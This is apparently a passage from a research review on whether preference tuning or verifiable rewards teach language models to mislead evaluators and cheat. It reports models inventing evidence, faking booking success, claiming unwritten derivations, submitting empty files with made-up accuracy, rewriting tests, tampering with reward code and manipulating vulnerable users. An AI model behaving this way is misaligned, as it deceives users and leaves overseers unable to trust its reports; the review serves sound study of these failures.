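Wen and colleagues used the two-test reward in place of human raters because they had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

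The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples of the task, then applied PPO. People judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. On QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On APPS, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

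| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

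Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it failed.

Approval can rise because evaluators accept more right outputs or more wrong ones, and the first two columns are enough to separate the two. Approval $A$ counts outputs that are right and approved plus those that are wrong and approved. The error rate $E$ counts outputs that are right and rejected plus those that are wrong and approved. If correctness stays the same, then

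$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved}) = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta(\text{right and approved}) = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}.$$

After RLHF, the share of APPS programs that were wrong but approved by evaluators rose by about 14.4 percentage points, while the share that were right and approved fell by about 0.1, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. On QuALITY with the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by about 8.4 points, and the share that were right and accepted rose by about 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, the first share rose by about 10.8 points and the second fell by about 4.8.

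The evaluators were no less careful with the tuned model. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Errors also increased for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on APPS).

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to see what had misled them. On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the tuned model's was more convincing. It supported one wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. On APPS, the tuned model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first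 test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training on simple tests produces programs that handle simple inputs, which are also what people try. Either way, the evaluators' checks became less informative because the training reward had relied on similar checks.

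To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness, using the benchmark's answers and all its unit tests. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". In this study, training on a complete check of the outcome therefore made the model less misleading than training on a reward based on human preferences.

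### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study and re-ran part of it. They argue that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result.

During PPO on QuALITY, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could judge whether an argument sounded plausible, but could not check whether the story supported it. The model answering the questions received only the start of each story, because the code cut it to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

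This left very little room for correctness to improve. If a model answers correctly whenever the shortened story contains the answer and guesses between the two options otherwise, its expected accuracy on the validation set is

$$0.136 + \frac{0.864}{2} \approx 57\%.$$

Chandna and colleagues report that accuracy in the original run with the general reward model was about 52% before PPO and about 50% after. Even perfect training could have added only about five points, unless the model found clues in the wording of the questions, so guessing and then arguing persuasively was close to the best available strategy. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the run, the trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

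They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts, so that both models received the full story. They also had the model reason before answering instead of justifying an answer it had already given. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 36% to about 70%.

The 36% starting accuracy exaggerates the gain, since guessing would give 50%. It was probably low partly because some responses early in training ran out of space before reaching an answer. Chandna and colleagues elsewhere give a fairer comparison, with accuracy at 49% before PPO and 72% after. A gain of 23 points from a reward model trained on human preferences is still strong evidence that preference tuning can teach a model to answer correctly when it is able to.

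In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the run did not meet their criterion for reward hacking. The missing story therefore explains why accuracy couldn't improve, but withholding it was not enough to reproduce the original pattern. The change of model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately.

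Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They withheld the article from the reward model to simulate a person with too little time to check a long article. They still call the deception unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded misleading people. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about what counts as intended.

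The reply's point about hurried raters is a good reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer. The evaluators in the study could also consult the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgement it was meant to imitate. The paper did not mention either restriction, so readers could reasonably have assumed that the model was given the stories.

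The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, used a different base model, and did not repeat the human study. Their prompts also describe a program that marks quotations as verified if they match the story, which would have given the reward model some protection against invented evidence. Most importantly, a more accurate model can still be more misleading when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, while approval of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved then falls from about 24% to 20%. Users would be misled less often overall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Only a new human study could show whether this happens.

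The critique casts less doubt on the APPS result. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not re-run this setting, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

The APPS reward came from unit tests. This was outcome-based training in the narrow sense, with a weak check, although Wen and colleagues call it RLHF because they chose the tests to imitate raters. The APPS result, the better-supported half of the study, therefore can't show what a model learns from human preferences alone. It does support the view that a grader that checks too little, whether a person or a program, can teach a model to satisfy the check rather than do the task well.

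Neither task let the model admit failure. On QuALITY it had to choose an answer and defend it, though arguing for a wrong answer with invented evidence does fit the definition of fake success. On APPS it submitted only code, with no report on whether the code worked. The study measures how convincing wrong outputs are, not how often a model claims success after a failure.

### Ratings from users

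Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but they attribute it to user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgements. Annotators usually get instructions and have no stake in the answer, whereas users may rate a reply highly because it was pleasant or supported something they wanted to do.

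In the earlier *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that included personal advice and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. In the booking setting, this included faking success by telling users that a booking had gone through when the system had returned an error.

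Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models also learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this. Further safety training and filtering by language-model judges helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

These users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would reward a false booking. A real customer would eventually discover that the booking didn't exist, but a rating collected at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect this. Such a rating is like the comparisons in the earlier example that the rater made without running the tests.

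A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update within days. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

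The GPT-4o update is good evidence that a preference signal can make a widely used model worse without its developer noticing before release. It is weaker evidence about user ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. The fault OpenAI described was excessive agreement, and its account does not address whether the update also made GPT-4o more likely to report failed tasks as finished.

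*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for a broader effect, which it calls indifference to truth. An indifferent model's statements depend less on what it takes to be true, though it doesn't necessarily state what it takes to be false. The study compares Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, using benchmarks that include advice to shoppers, and concludes that the problem emerges "systematically" when training follows people's stated preferences. It also distinguishes several forms of the behaviour, including unsupported claims and true but misleading statements.

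Indifference to truth could plausibly lead to fake success, since a model that recommends a product without regard to its features might also report on a repair without regard to the tests, but the study did not measure this. The RLHF models also came from one earlier project, so the result may reflect how that project collected and rewarded feedback. A separate part of the study tested five finished chat models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on political questions. It did not test versions of those models from before preference tuning, so its results can't show what the tuning contributed.

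### Before and after tuning in open models

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave models harmful requests and asked them to choose between refusing, complying and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. To test whether RLHF encourages the pretence, the researchers compared open models' checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning with those from after DPO, and found no clear effect. They describe six checkpoints, but the results list five models, each with both versions.

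| Model | Faked compliance after fine-tuning | Faked compliance after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 8B | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| MiroThinker 14B | 0% | 0% |
| MiroThinker 32B | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.2% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.44). This is only weak evidence that there is no effect, because with five models in each group, the statistical test can reach significance only if the groups hardly overlap. The individual models also moved in opposite directions, and the 7.2% for the larger Tülu model varied greatly between repeated runs.

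Pretending to comply with a harmful request is also an unusual kind of fake success, because the prompt presented it as a legitimate option and a model might choose it to avoid doing harm. A model that never pretends in this situation might still report a failed repair as finished. A GPT model also judged Tülu 3's preference pairs, so the comparison provides little evidence about human raters.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports clearer changes in how tuned models present their work. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences. One version answered directly, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other reasoned first. Using prompts from two chat benchmarks, the researchers compared each version before and after reinforcement learning.

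| Feature of responses | Change with ordinary RLHF | Change when the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that end by inviting more conversation | +17.6 percentage points | +23.2 percentage points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 percentage points | +21.7 percentage points |

Self-praise, such as introducing a response as a comprehensive answer or a thorough report, is the feature closest to a false claim of success. Bhaskar and colleagues' result shows that rewards based on human preferences can encourage a model to praise its own work. They counted such phrases but did not check whether the answers were comprehensive or thorough, so some of the praise may have been accurate.

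Other scores suggest that presentation improved more than knowledge did. With ordinary RLHF, the model's score on WildBench, a chat benchmark that runs from −100 to 100, rose from −10.6 to 33.2. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell slightly from 26.4% to 24.5%, and its score on a broader knowledge test rose from 59.7% to 61.2%. This resembles the result in Wen and colleagues, where approval rose but correctness stayed flat. However, chat benchmarks reward explanation and organization as well as facts, so scores can also rise because answers are clearer and better organized. The model also improved on competition mathematics, from 13.0% to 18.8%, although the reward did not check mathematical answers.

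In a separate test, Bhaskar and colleagues planted a flaw in the reward by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to any response that contained the word "absolutely". With ordinary RLHF, the word appeared in 3% of responses both at the start and after 40 steps, but in 19% by step 70 and 95% by step 100. With the version that reasoned first, it appeared in 96% by step 70. A developer who inspected the first model at step 40 would have seen no sign of the flaw, so a short run without visible problems gives only limited reassurance that the reward is sound.

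### Claims that satisfy an AI judge

The most direct measurement of fake success comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to answer open-ended questions in health and science. Each question had a rubric that assigned points to criteria, such as stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A language model, Qwen3-32B, did all the grading, with no human involved. It decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the points earned divided by the maximum available.

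One model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on responses from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, then with reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. On the science questions, it increasingly described its answers as correct and complete instead of supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

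One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model's response stated that it had derived the distribution and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, but it did not include the derivation. The judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which gave explicit formulas, received 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Because only the flagged responses were regraded, their average loss was

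$$\frac{0.830 - 0.404}{0.752} \approx 0.57.$$

With this instruction, the judge therefore withdrew credit worth more than half of the maximum score on a typical flagged response. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the regrading relied on the same fallible judge. When GPT-4o-mini had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content, it scored this training method at 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those scores may come from other checkpoints, so they don't contradict the fall to 0.404, but they suggest that it may not be typical.

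The weak judge did not produce the behaviour on its own. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained another model with the same judge but a different first stage. In that stage, the model wrote its own responses, and the teacher guided it by supplying probabilities for each next token. After the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

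They suggest that the fine-tuning data explains the difference. The teacher had instructions to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and its responses may have combined real answers with claims of having met the criteria. A model that copied both could then learn during reinforcement learning that the claims alone were enough to score well. This fits the earlier point that a behaviour needs less reward to become dominant if the starting model already shows it often.

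The explanation remains a hypothesis, and removing the instruction did not solve the problem. In a separate run where the teacher was not told to maximize its score, the fine-tuned model learned to write outlines of answers without the required content. The judge still gave these outlines credit, and boasts about the missing work were no longer needed to earn it.

This training closely resembles preference tuning, since the reward is a judge's approval and no program checks the result. Like the false bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, it shows that a model can learn to fake success from approval alone. In both cases, however, the grader was software. A comparable result with human raters would require people to score responses like the one missing its derivation. A rater who looked for the derivation would notice its absence much more easily than a bug in a long program.

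## Whether cheating follows preference tuning or verifiable rewards

A model can learn to fake success from approval alone, as the experiments with false bookings and a missing derivation showed. Those experiments did not measure how much of the cheating in released models comes from approval. One way to estimate this is to give the same tasks to models with different training and count how often each one cheats. Two studies from 2026 did this and found far more cheating in models that had a lot of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but both used labels that make their comparison models sound freer of such rewards than they were.

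### Reasoning models and their relatives

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers didn't intend. Three involve code. In one, a data-entry task, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grading script checks little more than the format of the answers. A model that invents an answer without mentioning the empty file has both gamed the specification and faked success. The other two give the model a programming problem with one incorrect unit test, and differ in whether the problem is easy or hard. The model games the specification if its code passes every test. The remaining settings include one where a sales agent can reach its quota by logging invalid sales, and one where a customer-service agent can withhold a feedback link from angry customers.

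The researchers tested four pairs of open-weight models: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think 32B. In every pair, the model with more reasoning training gamed the specification more often, by 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings, where it roughly quadrupled. The researchers note that much of the reinforcement learning for these models used coding tasks, which could explain the larger rise in those settings.

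Some of the rise may reflect ability, however. In complicated settings such as data entry, the less trained models often made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. A measured rate combines two things:

$$P(\text{gaming}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{gaming} \mid \text{opportunity}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gets a chance to cheat in 20% of runs and a better-trained one in 80%, and that both cheat in half of those runs. Their gaming rates are 10% and 40%, a relative rise of 300%, even though both models cheat equally often when they can. The rise was much smaller in the non-coding settings, which are probably a better guide to the models' tendency to cheat because several of them need little skill.

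### Tasks that a model can solve honestly

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives agents multi-step tasks that they can solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures.

Each task also has a harder variant that takes more work to solve honestly but has the same shortcuts. The table gives results for six of the 13 models.

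| Model | Standard tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability explains less of the difference in exploit rates here. V3 and R1-Zero completed similar shares of the tasks, but R1-Zero used exploits about 23 times as often. Opus 4.5 and o3 also had nearly equal success rates, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%, respectively.

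The low rates depend partly on how easy the tasks are. All 13 models cheated more on the hard variants, and the ratio of R1-Zero's cheating rate to V3's fell from 23 to about 6. A chat model that almost never cheats on a standard task may cheat noticeably more often when the honest solution takes longer.

The low rates also reflect very few exploits. The paper's description implies about 275 observations per model (240 separately scored steps and 35 longer chains), which fits its confidence intervals. A rate of 0.6% would then be one or two exploits, and 13.9% would be about 38. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it could easily explain the difference between V3 and GPT-4o. The breakdown by task type is harder to accept, because Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on data-pipeline tasks, where the stated design allows at most 95 observations and a single exploit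 would give a rate above 1%.

### What the labels leave out

V3's training included rule-based rewards, so neither "pre-RL" (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' label) nor "SFT-focused" (Thaman's) describes it accurately. V3 also isn't an earlier stage of R1, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe R1 as trained from it. Both models were built on V3-Base, and V3 learned partly from an internal version of R1.

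The other pairs have similar problems. Alibaba tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5 on preference pairs built from passed and failed checks. The first Olmo checkpoint had learned to imitate reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and R1, the more heavily trained models in two of the other pairs. The second Olmo checkpoint adds DPO and verifiable rewards, so the 32% rise between the checkpoints can't be credited to either stage alone. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge this pair's peculiarities and suggest that the imitated traces explain why its rise was the smallest of the four.

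The two studies, then, compare models that had less outcome-based training with models that had more. If verifiable rewards encourage cheating, models trained with more of them should cheat more, and they did. But a researcher who says that a model was merely prompted usually wants to know how a model behaves without any such training, and neither study measured that.

The gap between V3 and R1-Zero also has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, or V3's fine-tuning and preference tuning may have lowered a tendency that V3-Base already had. Only a test of V3-Base could distinguish between them. Thaman calls the comparison observational and notes that the two models differ in their whole post-training. That description is more careful than the label "SFT-focused".

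Thaman also points out that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models with more reasoning training cheated more. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek's result was an accident of how its models were trained. But only DeepSeek had published enough for Thaman to verify its models' training, so sorting the closed models into "production-aligned" and "RL-reasoning" involves some guesswork. Even the production-aligned models had reinforcement learning, which Thaman describes as one component of a broader process for GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 models.

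### What the rates do and don't rule out

R1-Zero never had preference tuning, yet it cheated more than any other model on Thaman's benchmark, so preference tuning is not necessary for cheating. Answers from OpenAI models in V3-Base's pretraining data probably don't explain R1-Zero's cheating, because V3 shares that pretraining and hardly cheated on the standard tasks. Preference tuning could still be sufficient to cause cheating, since a behaviour can have more than one cause.

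RL training alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The two Claude 4.5 models are RL-trained, but neither exploited a standard task, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the exploit rate is 1.3%. Anthropic may have closed the loopholes in its training tasks, relied less on such tasks, or trained the models specifically not to cheat. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities.

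Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Claude model, provides more direct evidence about causes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic said the model special-cased tests at least partly because its reinforcement learning had rewarded this. A developer can inspect what earned reward during training, while outsiders can only compare finished models. Thaman measured an exploit rate of 3.9% for this model, well above the rates for the later Claude models and well below the rate for o3. Cheating apparently depends a great deal on which behaviour the verifiable rewards reinforced, as Bottman and Oblomkov also found in their small models.

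The low but non-zero exploit rates of V3 and GPT-4o have several possible explanations. Preference tuning could have encouraged some shortcuts, pretraining text contains plenty of examples of people taking them, and earlier outcome signals could have reinforced them. The type of exploit is a small clue. V3 mostly exploited leaks, using answers or metadata it found beside the task files, while R1-Zero and o3 more often faked intermediate steps or tampered with the evaluation. An agent can come across a leak while exploring its files, so using one requires less of a learned habit than rewriting a checker. Thaman also checked 50 runs that the automatic classifier had flagged and found three false alarms, all borderline leaks. If V3 had only one or two exploits, a single false alarm would greatly change its rate.

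### A model trained only to be helpful

A study by Denison and colleagues comes closer to a baseline in which cheating was not rewarded. According to Anthropic's summary, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), they trained models on a series of gameable tasks, starting with one that rewarded agreement with the user's political views. A later task rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final test, the model could edit the reward calculation in a version of its own training code, which it had never been trained to do.

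Models that had gone through the series tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. With that many independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.003%. Training for helpfulness apparently didn't produce this kind of tampering by itself. The result is weaker evidence about milder cheating, because editing the reward code was the most extreme act in the study. It also doesn't show how the helpfulness training affected false reports.

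The same study gives some support to the worry about preference tuning. Models that had learned to agree with users began altering checklists before they had any training on them. Rewarding a model for pleasing users could therefore lead it to cheat on tasks, even if raters never saw a task on which it had cheated. However, the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the models they were in training, and gave them a private space for planning.

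Anthropic also reports that training the sycophancy away substantially reduced reward tampering but didn't eliminate it. Adding training with a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference. So preference tuning may fail to remove cheating that a model has already learned, even if it can prevent it.

### Following one model through its training

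A better experiment would extend the proposed comparison of Tülu 3's last two checkpoints to every stage of a model's training. It would run the same cheating tasks on the base model and on the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards, to see at which stage the cheating rate changes. Several studies have made similar comparisons for related behaviours, but none tested the checkpoints on a full set of agent tasks.

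In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for invented references in the output of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A fake reference makes a claim look established when it isn't, so it counts as fake success. Naboulsi asked 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four prompts. Some questions were about well-known works, some were about obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. Naboulsi then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

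| Checkpoint | Odds of a fake citation, relative to base (all three models) | Responses with a citation (Tülu 3 8B) | Citations per response (Tülu 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 21.3% | 0.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 61.5% | 0.89 |
| After DPO | 17.1 | 79.8% | 1.37 |
| Final | 17.0 | 80.3% | 1.41 |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither comparisons nor rewards. The odds rose further after DPO, although the confidence intervals for the two stages overlap widely. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, made no difference. This is unsurprising for Tülu 3, since those rewards covered mathematics and checkable instructions and did not reward citing anything.

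The last two columns suggest a less worrying explanation for much of the pattern. Base models rarely cite sources, so they have few chances to fake a citation, while tuned models cite more because they follow instructions better. Asking for sources raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in the tuned models but lowered it from 9% to below 1% in the base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the rate much less. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking, because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results.

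Unlike the other base models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, behaved much like a tuned model. It faked citations in 48% of ordinary responses and 72% of responses to prompts that asked for sources. Naboulsi does not explain the difference, but a plausible cause is that the model's pretraining data included text from tuned Qwen2 models.

We can't learn much about human raters from the DPO stage in these models either. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o scored finished responses for OLMo 2 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the highest average became the preferred one. A response containing a false claim could therefore win if the claim added more to its helpfulness score than it took from its truthfulness and honesty scores, or if GPT-4o didn't notice that the claim was false.

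### When the rate rises and then falls

Measuring a model only at the start and end of a training stage can miss large changes in between. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on 76 prompts. They used GPT-4o to flag responses that contained reasoning about evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or similar strategies. It flagged 25.0% of responses after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after DPO. During training on verifiable rewards, the share reached 46.1% at step 200 and then fell to 11.8% in the final model.

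This looks like weak evidence that preference tuning did harm and stronger evidence that verifiable rewards eventually undid it. Between the first two checkpoints, 18 prompts became problematic and 8 stopped being problematic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. From fine-tuning to the final model, 3 became problematic and 13 stopped, and the same figure is about 2%.

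The peak is also uncertain. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 (presumably tokens), and a reasoning model can reach that limit before it answers. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the cap might explain part of the fall.

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think came from a strong and a weak model rather than from raters, and the prompts were requests for text rather than tasks the model could cheat on. So the study doesn't show that human preferences raise cheating or that verifiable rewards lower it. The missing experiment should still include checkpoints from within the verifiable stage, because in this study, testing only step 200 would lead to the opposite conclusion about that stage's effect from testing only the final model.

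Averages can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how easily users could talk models out of an answer, using 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. In most lineages, the behaviour was already present before post-training. Across 29 of the lineages, the effect of an opposing opinion on answers typically changed by 11 percentage points between the base model and the final model, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

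The base model predicted little about which questions the final model gave way on, while the checkpoint after DPO predicted most of the pattern. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, that checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for another developer's model tuned from the same base. Two checkpoints with equal cheating rates could likewise cheat on different tasks, so experimenters should compare results task by task.

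Other habits from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data also generally survived the later stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that DPO and verifiable rewards sometimes strengthened these habits and sometimes weakened them, with no predictable pattern.

### Cheating that one stage plants and another brings out

A more basic weakness of comparing neighbouring checkpoints is that a training stage can plant a tendency without visibly changing behaviour. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Countdown-Code* with a simple arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test so that everything passes. A separate check against the original puzzle shows whether the solution is real.

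Eight small models were first trained directly with a reward for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 puzzles and kept the 15,599 responses that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The researchers used these 15,599 responses to fine-tune the models that had not learned to cheat, then trained those models with the same reward as before. The models almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, but most began to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still didn't learn to cheat.

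Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning alone produced this result in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would have made reinforcement learning look responsible for all of the cheating, although the same reward had caused none without the contaminated data. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Like the filter for Llama 3's coding dialogues, their original filter had the weakness of accepting any response whose tests passed at the end.

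What the model learned carried over to other tasks in a different form. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the researchers counted those that cheated, for instance by returning the expected values directly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before the experiment to 38% after both stages. Counting only solutions that pass is a sensible way to separate cheating from ability, because a model that solves nothing would otherwise appear not to cheat.

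The study's HumanEval results count Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the "base" models, although Alibaba had already tuned it with outcome-based preference pairs. The puzzle prompt also told models that they would be rewarded only if the test passed, and asked them to return the test file along with the solution, which made cheating unusually easy. The experiment had no DPO stage, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning can plant a tendency to cheat in the same way. A rater who approves a few rewritten tests might have an effect similar to o4-mini's examples, but Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this.

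### How to run the missing experiment

Because stages can interact, the experiment needs models that skipped some of them. Olmo 3 makes this possible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 public checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter size, including six "RL-Zero" models that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Together with the Think models, they allow a comparison of four kinds of training history:

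| | Without the verifiable stage | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning or DPO** | Base | RL-Zero |
| **Fine-tuning and DPO** | Think after DPO | Final Think |

If reinforcement learning raises cheating by a similar amount in both rows, the earlier stages probably matter little to its effect. A much larger rise in the second row would suggest that fine-tuning or DPO had made the model more likely to learn to cheat, and a much smaller rise would suggest that they had made it less likely. Also testing Olmo 3 Think after fine-tuning but before DPO would help separate the effects of the two stages. The comparison would be imperfect because the RL-Zero models trained on different prompts and Think's fine-tuning data contained traces from models trained with verifiable rewards. Think also wasn't trained to use tools, so the tasks would have to allow cheating in a single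 response, as the arithmetic puzzle does.

The experiment would also need far more runs than Thaman's benchmark used. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 2,300 independent runs per checkpoint. Detecting a difference between 4% and 8% would take about 550. The experiment would therefore need far fewer runs if it used harder tasks, on which even the chat models in Thaman's study cheated about 4% of the time.

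## How to classify a training history and read a "merely prompted" result

Comparing a model's checkpoints is the best way to find out which training stage produced its cheating, but most published results are about finished models whose earlier checkpoints are not public. Readers have to decide how strong a conclusion those results support, given what the developer has disclosed.

The phrase "merely prompted" makes this harder because it describes the experimenters' work, but readers often apply it to the developer's work too. The procedure below separates the two. It and its six classes are this reference's own proposal, not an established standard.

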